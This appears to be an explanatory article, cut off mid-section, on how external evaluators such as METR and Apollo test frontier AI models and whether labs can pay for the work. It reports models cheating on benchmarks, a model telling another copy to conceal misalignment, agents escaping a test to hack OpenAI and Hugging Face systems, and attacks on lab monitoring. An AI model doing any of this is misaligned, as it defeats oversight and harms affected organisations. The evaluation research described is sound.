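# External evaluation of frontier AI: can it be bought, or must it be funded as research?

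## What do external evaluators do, and who are they?

External evaluators are organisations that test frontier models, the most capable AI models, from outside the companies that build them. Those companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are known in the field as labs. The work ranges from a few days of tests before a model's release to an investigation after something has gone wrong. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, said that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do it.

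Two of the best-known evaluators take different approaches to funding. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, relies mainly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access from them. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* nonetheless lists both among the "independent evaluators" with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026.

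So either payment matters less than METR's policy implies, or "independent" is being used to mean quite different things. METR thinks getting its money elsewhere helps keep its research accurate. Apollo wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries did, with inspectors paid a fair price for their work. Which has the better case depends a lot on what the work involves.

### Capability, elicitation and propensity

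A capability evaluation measures the best performance a tester can get from a model. In an early example from 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, wanted to know whether a language model could keep itself running without help by acquiring resources, copying itself and coping with new obstacles. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". Letting a model attempt the whole thing would have been reckless, so the team wrote 12 smaller tasks. The easiest was finding a piece of information in a file, and one of the hardest was fine-tuning another language model (training it further on selected examples).

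One of the tasks was a phishing attack. The team told an agent built on GPT-4 to obtain a particular student's Harvard login by email. The student was a volunteer, staff oversaw every step, and no message left the organisation. According to ARC Evals, the agent failed in fairly mundane ways. It researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing login page, and repeatedly clicked the wrong element on a web host's site, so the page never went online. The four agents in the study, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks.

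The team chose the tasks so that an agent unable to do almost all of them would be unlikely to manage the full feat. Failure is therefore reassuring, but success on all 12 would have removed that reassurance without showing that the agent could manage the full feat.

A low score in a capability evaluation can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out, so it is reassuring only if the tester tried hard enough. A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, ARC Evals had to write programs, known as scaffolding, that let the model run code, read and write files and browse the web. Elicitation is the use of such tools, along with prompts and extra training, to bring out a model's full ability. It can change the result a good deal. ARC Evals tested an early version of GPT-4 and the version that OpenAI launched, which OpenAI had trained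 further to be helpful and harmless. The launched version completed three more of the 12 tasks, although nobody had trained it for them. That is a big difference, but with so few tasks its size is only a rough guide. ARC Evals did not think its agents captured everything the models could do.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do if pushed. A very simple one might give an agent a routine office task and access to a setting that turns off monitoring of its work, then count how often the agent turns monitoring off without being asked. Apollo has specialised in roughly this kind of test. It mainly studies scheming, by which it means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

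The two sorts of test are easy to confuse. In December 2024 Apollo reported that several of six frontier models could scheme "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal" (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). Because the models were nudged, this is mostly a finding about capability, and it leaves open how often they would scheme in ordinary work. Apollo later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are copies saved before the final version. Such a comparison seems more useful than a single percentage, since there is no agreed safe rate of sabotage.

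A model that recognises a propensity test may behave well for as long as the test lasts. This problem, known as evaluation awareness, affects capability tests less. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe that nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal beyond the task. But he also said that it is very hard to generalise results beyond the specific settings of the test.

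Evaluators also test the protections around a model. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with a colleague from Redwood. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. Of the work evaluators do, this looks most like a service that security firms already sell.

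### Why a lab's own tests may not satisfy outsiders

Labs run all these kinds of test themselves, and in some respects they are better placed to, because they have the final model, the training data and the people who built it. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, thinks internal testing is not enough. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he says that nobody forces the labs to work with outside experts, and that they "kind of write their own rules". He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits.

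A lab that tests its own model has an interest in a good result, because a bad one may delay the release. It can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything by stopping elicitation a little early, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell. Labs usually publish their results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR found that labs can give little detail about how they reached those results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

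Another reason for using outside evaluators depends less on suspicion. NPR explained that outsiders bring specialist knowledge and a different point of view, so they can come up with new ways to probe a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. In addition to its own tests of GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

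An outsider's test is not necessarily better than the lab's own. An outsider who has only a weak version of the model and isn't allowed to train it further may well measure less than the lab does, and the lab can still name the outsider in its system card. ARC Evals was in roughly this position in its first year.

### Research collaborator, contractor or auditor

ARC Evals, now METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, before either was released publicly. OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in the model's system card, including an episode in which the agent dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The episode drew more attention than the team had expected. Some people took the testing for an audit and assumed that METR was, or meant to become, an auditor.

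METR corrected this in a post that was online by May 2024, writing that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or else a research collaboration. The work took place under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. The labs had made no formal commitment to use the results in their release decisions, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI had conceded in its system card that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, and that they would need both before anyone could reach "a reliable judgment" about the model's risky abilities.

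These gaps suggest what an audit would involve. An auditor checks a company against stated criteria, with a defined right to information and a duty to report. A research collaborator works with the lab on a question that interests both, and has no duty to give the public a verdict on the lab. Apollo and OpenAI collaborated in this way in 2025 on a study of training models not to scheme. A contractor does a defined job for a client, who decides what to do with the result.

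Sometimes one has to read the terms to tell which role an evaluator is playing. Goodfire, for instance, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It is one of the four organisations on OpenAI's November 2026 list, but its task is to help monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. That seems right, even though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

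Apollo and METR started with different ambitions. Apollo said in its 2023 founding announcement that it meant to be an external auditor of the labs. METR wrote in its post that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed. It wanted to develop the science of evaluation and design procedures that governments, labs or other third parties could use. Since then METR has taken on work that looks more like inspection, including published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. It still lacks an auditor's powers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information could appear.

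Few organisations, if any, fully do an auditor's job. The British and American government institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. AVERI's launch paper ranks audits on four levels and places current practice, with its limited testing and restricted access, at roughly the lowest. No law required third-party evaluations as of late September 2026, according to NPR. That month, California's governor signed bills to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

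An evaluator's role does not determine whether labs can pay for its work. In the 2023 pilots, METR took no money from the labs, only model access and computing credits, and it still had no right to publish. A paid evaluator's contract could in principle include that right.

### The organisations

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In September 2023 the team announced that it would become a separate organisation, and in December it took its present name. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and most of the later entries are labelled "partnership". The exceptions among the model evaluations are three studies of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR did without company involvement. It could do so because anyone could download those models, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's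 consent to test a private one.

Apollo Research started in London a few months after those first pilots, with a team of eight. It said in its founding announcement that it would concentrate on deception and study both how models behave and what happens inside them. It called this approach "narrow and deep", compared with ARC's "broad and less deep" one, and considered the two complementary. At first Apollo had no legal form of its own and operated under Rethink Priorities, a research charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Much of its early funding was philanthropic, including a $2,178,700 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

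The table shows these two beside eight others as they stood in late 2026.

| Organisation | Legal form | What it tests | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous abilities of AI agents; unintended behaviour; monitoring systems | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming, deception and sabotage | Fees, start-up investment and some philanthropy |
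| Transluce | Nonprofit | Behaviour and inner workings of models, with tools it builds for other evaluators | Raises donations |
| Goodfire | Company | Model internals during training | Not confirmed |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Risks of losing control of AI; monitoring systems | Not confirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Security risks of frontier models, and safeguards against misuse | Public money |
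| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Hacking, chemical and biological abilities; security of AI agents | Public money |
| Irregular | Company | Hacking abilities | Not confirmed |
| Vals AI | For-profit company | Performance on the tasks of particular industries | Investors: a $40 million round announced in August 2026 |
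| Faculty | Part of Accenture, the consulting firm | Anthropic's safeguards, and whether its models act in line with human values | Anthropic pays for this work |

The American centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

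The columns overlap. The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself and also helps fund METR, so a little of METR's income from "donations" is public money. An evaluator's legal form is also a poor guide to who pays it. Apollo Research was already working with OpenAI in 2024, while still under its charity sponsor, and it published its policy of asking for fees two months before it became a company. Faculty is the clearest case of an evaluator paid by the company it inspects. According to CNBC, Anthropic said in its announcement that it would pay directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

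## What happens in an evaluation, from first access to published report?

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. This case is useful to follow from beginning to end because METR was fairly open about its terms with OpenAI, and because the main measurement didn't work, so METR had to reach its conclusion about risk in another way.

### The agreement, the access and the secrecy

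METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI was sharing sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR took no fee, in line with its policy. It does accept free access, including tokens (the small units of text labs use to measure model usage), and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided them.

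OpenAI supplied two versions of Sol through its API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. One was the final checkpoint. METR calls the other "railfree", which seems to mean that OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards. This helps when testing capability, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. This was already better access than in 2023, when ARC Evals never had access to the final version of GPT-4.

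METR also received Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Without it, testers often struggle to tell whether a model that gave a correct answer solved the problem or found a way around it. Before testing started, OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated private answers to a questionnaire that METR had first used for its pilot Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year.

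METR has to keep all this confidential, even from some of its own staff. Under rules it described in February 2026, staff assign information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover funding, policy work and relationships with labs as well as models. The tightest restrictions apply to what unreleased models can do, when METR will test them and which labs they belong to. Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its output. Other staff who know about the model know it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to the "playful-panda lab" even when both people know which lab that is.

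Some of the rules deal with less obvious leaks. A calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room can reveal a project. If an employee readily confirms that METR has no access to one model, declining to answer about the next can hint that it does have access. Staff should also be careful about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise following the rules in mock questioning, and METR logs slips and near-misses.

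The rules also restrict what the public can learn. METR's staff may make specific comparisons between labs if public information supports them, but METR asks them to avoid blanket statements outside official communication, such as saying that no lab has a model anywhere near able to do a certain task. Labs would probably share very little without such rules, but the rules mean that some of the outsiders who know most about unreleased models are among the least free to talk about them.

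Secrecy also depends on the security of METR's own computers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later that year attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR (2026) investigated with its security consultants and believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR tested Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, with the chance of success falling as the human time gets longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

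The estimate is less reliable for stronger models because long tasks are scarce. In this version of the suite, METR doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but only to 31 (METR, 2026). Just five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model can do most of the shorter tasks, its horizon depends largely on chance results on the few dozen longer ones.

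The more serious problem with Sol was cheating, which METR defines as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent set-up.

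METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and it reported what happened under three different decisions.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

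Sol's runs are the same in every row. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours and Sol passes by finding the answer in a hidden file. If METR counts the run as a failure, the curve drops at the long end and the horizon shortens. If METR counts it as a success, the curve stays high at lengths where few other tasks can pull it down, and the estimated horizon exceeds the length of any task in the suite. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out very little.

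The standard method may not give the right answer. A model that cheated on a task may have been able to do it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. But finding a flaw in a test may be much easier than doing the work, so 270 hours is probably far too high. More runs under the same conditions would do little to settle this if the model kept cheating on the long tasks. METR would need tasks that were harder to cheat on, or a way to stop the model from cheating.

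The rate of cheating depends partly on the test. METR thinks the prompts in its agent program and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. Sol had the highest detected rate among the public models in METR's set-up, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability found cheating attempts in 12% of Sol's samples, against 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

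The same kind of measurement had given a usable result in November 2025, when METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model. The range, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, was still wide, but every value in it was compatible with a low-risk, incremental improvement.

### From a failed measurement to a judgment about risk

METR did not consider any of Sol's three figures robust, so it relied on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy in which OpenAI defines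 dangerous levels of capability.

This seems a reasonable way to reach a verdict. An evaluator can judge that a model can't run a lab's research unaided without knowing whether its horizon is 11 hours or 71, provided other evidence puts its abilities close to those of models that plainly can't. But this method gives less assurance than a good measurement would. An argument from the trend works badly for a model that breaks the trend, which is the case an evaluator most wants to catch. OpenAI also supplied some of the evidence for the verdict on its own model.

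METR tested mainly for capability because it thinks that limited ability does more than good behaviour to keep current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It noticed some bad behaviour, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but found this reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported some of it. METR therefore thought that OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal use of models and for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

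By the same reasoning, a later model that behaved much better might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents that OpenAI shared already suggested this, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that nobody could check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

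Apollo's tests of Sol were similarly ambiguous. According to OpenAI's system card, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or recognised them just as often but mentioned it less. Apollo also looked for sandbagging, performing badly on purpose to hide an ability. In one of these assessments, Sol completely misidentified the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. In another, Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer questions incorrectly. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models.

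### Company review and publication

OpenAI then reviewed METR's draft. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property and would not seek to approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic.

The formal terms gave OpenAI much more power than the informal ones. METR disclosed in a note on independence that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish the parts that depended only on information that had since become public. That protection may not have covered the most important sentence in the evaluation, METR's judgment about automated research, because it drew on benchmark scores and incident reports that OpenAI had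 shared. METR told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Its note on independence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published seven months earlier, described the same non-disclosure and approval terms.

METR still thought the arrangement was worthwhile. It thinks a lab can reasonably check that an outside report doesn't reveal trade secrets, and it wanted to try out the content and mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR has a point, because a lab that had to give up its veto first might have shared no private material, leaving the evaluation without the raw reasoning or the incident reports.

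METR published its summary on 26 June. OpenAI's system card, dated 9 July, contains OpenAI's own summary of METR's report, labelled as such and with a link to the original. The card reports that Sol cheated unusually often and that METR had no robust time horizon for it, but gives none of the three estimates. It also includes OpenAI's explanation that better instruction following and training for persistence may lead the model to keep pursuing a task by means the test doesn't allow. This may well be true, but it describes the cheating more favourably than METR does.

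### Reviewing a lab's own case for safety

An evaluator can examine a lab's argument that its model is safe instead of testing the model. Anthropic sets out such arguments in what it calls risk reports, and METR reviewed the first of these in October 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

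One example is METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, and it examined eight specific ways this might happen (METR, 2026). METR received an unredacted version of the report dated 11 February and a revised one dated 3 March. It published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the first. Publishing both was a sensible precaution, because if METR had published only the second review, Anthropic could have repaired a weak argument after hearing METR's criticism, and the public would never have known.

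METR thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, but found problems with the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for misaligned behaviour. METR suspected evaluation awareness had weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. Among other things, it recommended investigating more deeply both evaluation awareness and reasoning in which a model disguises its aims.

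METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence, but it could not have been available when the lab was deciding whether to release the model. A review completed after release can improve the lab's next argument and inform the public, but it can't affect the launch.

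METR published a harsher review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That finding concerns Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still be low. But it shows that an unpaid reviewer working from a lab's private material can publish an unfavourable verdict.

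The terms and depth of these reviews vary a good deal, even within one company's report. The reviewers of a section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

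METR had much more information for the same report's section on automated research. It spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, working with internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR thought AI caused most of the speed-up.

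This gave METR a basis for disagreeing with the lab. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which a reviewer with only that report would have had a hard time finding out.

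Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This time, however, METR had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. The second reason is better from the public's point of view, but an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

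METR's tests of the labs' internal monitoring systems are another way of checking a lab's safety claims.

### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of hacking ability. They got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

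On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an outside investigation of seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. Six closely resembled questions in a proposal METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists these limits in some detail. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the report about what the agents did, but very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

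The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and wrote, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a much broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

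They then checked how complete their set of transcripts was. They picked 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Such a check matters when the company under investigation supplies the evidence. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not search it themselves, and they couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

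They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they had started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have grown out of their attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

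Three people could not read all this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to side with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on Sol. The investigators did not catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. Relying on Sol is a fairly serious weakness in the report's finer detail, but the main findings seem safer because the investigators could compare the messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

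OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation, but it provided the computing, and the team used around $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it had agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published report, so they paraphrased others. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the published report noted it.

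They also admitted, unusually, that they worried a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. There was no fee, so the pressure came from the need for access and good relations.

The investigation also casts some doubt on METR's June evaluation. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. In its June summary, METR was reassured by OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour and didn't mention the boards. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't noticed them yet, or hadn't told METR. Either way, METR seems to have been reassured too soon, though its separate judgment about what Sol was capable of doesn't depend on that reassurance.

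Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked into three outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it find out whether the incidents were isolated. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The initial term is eight weeks, and they can agree to extend it. METR's updates up to 5 November 2026 include no report from this investigation.

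### Joint research

In a 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI evaluated models and also tried to change how they behaved. They needed a proxy for scheming that they could count, so they used "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports problematic behaviour of this kind in controlled tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

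Punishing a model whenever it does something covert may just teach it to be more careful, and from the outside a model that has learned to hide its scheming looks the same as one that has stopped. The researchers tried deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to read a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. The first principle prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and raise the problem openly if it can't comply.

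They tested the retrained models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. The researchers who built these evaluations had not built the training environments, and they used different methods from those who had, so that a model couldn't do well simply by remembering its training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

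There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. First, on a separate OpenAI test, with conversations meant to represent real use of ChatGPT, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two reductions aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a different method, and it doesn't fully understand why the second was not larger. Second, evaluation awareness affects the results. Covert behaviour went up when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from a model's reasoning, and went down when they inserted such thoughts. The retrained models were also more aware of being tested than before, so some unknown part of the thirtyfold reduction may come from models getting better at spotting a test.

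OpenAI led most of the training and provided the infrastructure for it. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, but it also built training environments, and the two teams shared their training and test data. OpenAI gave Apollo rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini during the project. The method required this access, which OpenAI controlled. This arrangement suits research well, but an auditor could hardly certify a model it had helped to train.

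### What each side gives and gets

The lab mainly contributes access to unreleased models, raw reasoning, internal records, computing credits and its researchers' time. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke in some depth with the Hugging Face investigators during an unusually busy period for the company. In return, the lab gets an outsider's tests and criticism. OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report on the incident. The lab can also tell the public that outsiders have looked, which has some value to it even when they have examined fairly little.

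The evaluator contributes expertise and labour, and gets material it could not study anywhere else. METR says it evaluates models both to understand their capabilities and to try out arrangements for third-party evaluation. The second purpose helps explain why METR has accepted terms that an auditor would probably refuse. It can learn from an imperfect arrangement and ask for a better one next time. For example, the right to disclose redactions in its November reports was an improvement on its terms in June.

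A lab could order some of this work under an ordinary service contract, such as a run of the Time Horizon suite or a review of a document by a certain date. But the work often changed after it began. The Hugging Face investigation tripled in length because the first data were inadequate, and the Apollo study raised a second question about why models behaved better when they suspected a test. In Sol's case, a contractor hired to measure a time horizon could have met the specification by delivering METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours. METR's more useful finding was that its own test had stopped giving a reliable answer, which is a normal research result but awkward to specify in a contract.

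## Why is a frontier evaluation hard to order like a penetration test or a security certificate?

Companies routinely buy inspections of their own security, so anyone who says that frontier evaluation can't be bought has to explain why it is different. People give two reasons and often conflate them. One is that the method is unfinished, so the work is still research and needs research funding. The other is that payment biases the findings. Either could be true without the other, since a client's money can bias an inspection whose method was settled decades ago, and an immature test can give a wrong answer even when nobody has paid for it. A comparison with security services is mostly relevant to the first reason.

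### What a security buyer gets

In a penetration test, a client has people attack its systems to find the weaknesses before a criminal does. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the American standards institute, divides the work into four phases. During planning, the two sides agree on the rules and goals, and the client's management approves the test. The testers then gather information about the network and check what is running there against databases of known vulnerabilities. Next they attack, often combining several weaknesses to get further than any one would allow, and they report what they found. A large buyer can standardise much of this. The US General Services Administration, for example, has its own templates for the rules of engagement and the report (*Conducting Penetration Test Exercises*, 2022).

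A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls at a company that provides a service to others, such as cloud storage. In the fuller version, type 2, the company describes its system, and its management asserts in writing that the controls suited their purpose and worked throughout a stated period. The auditor then gives an opinion on those assertions and describes the tests behind it. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, lists the published documents that contain the criteria. The auditor assesses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company kept its own commitments on matters such as security and privacy.

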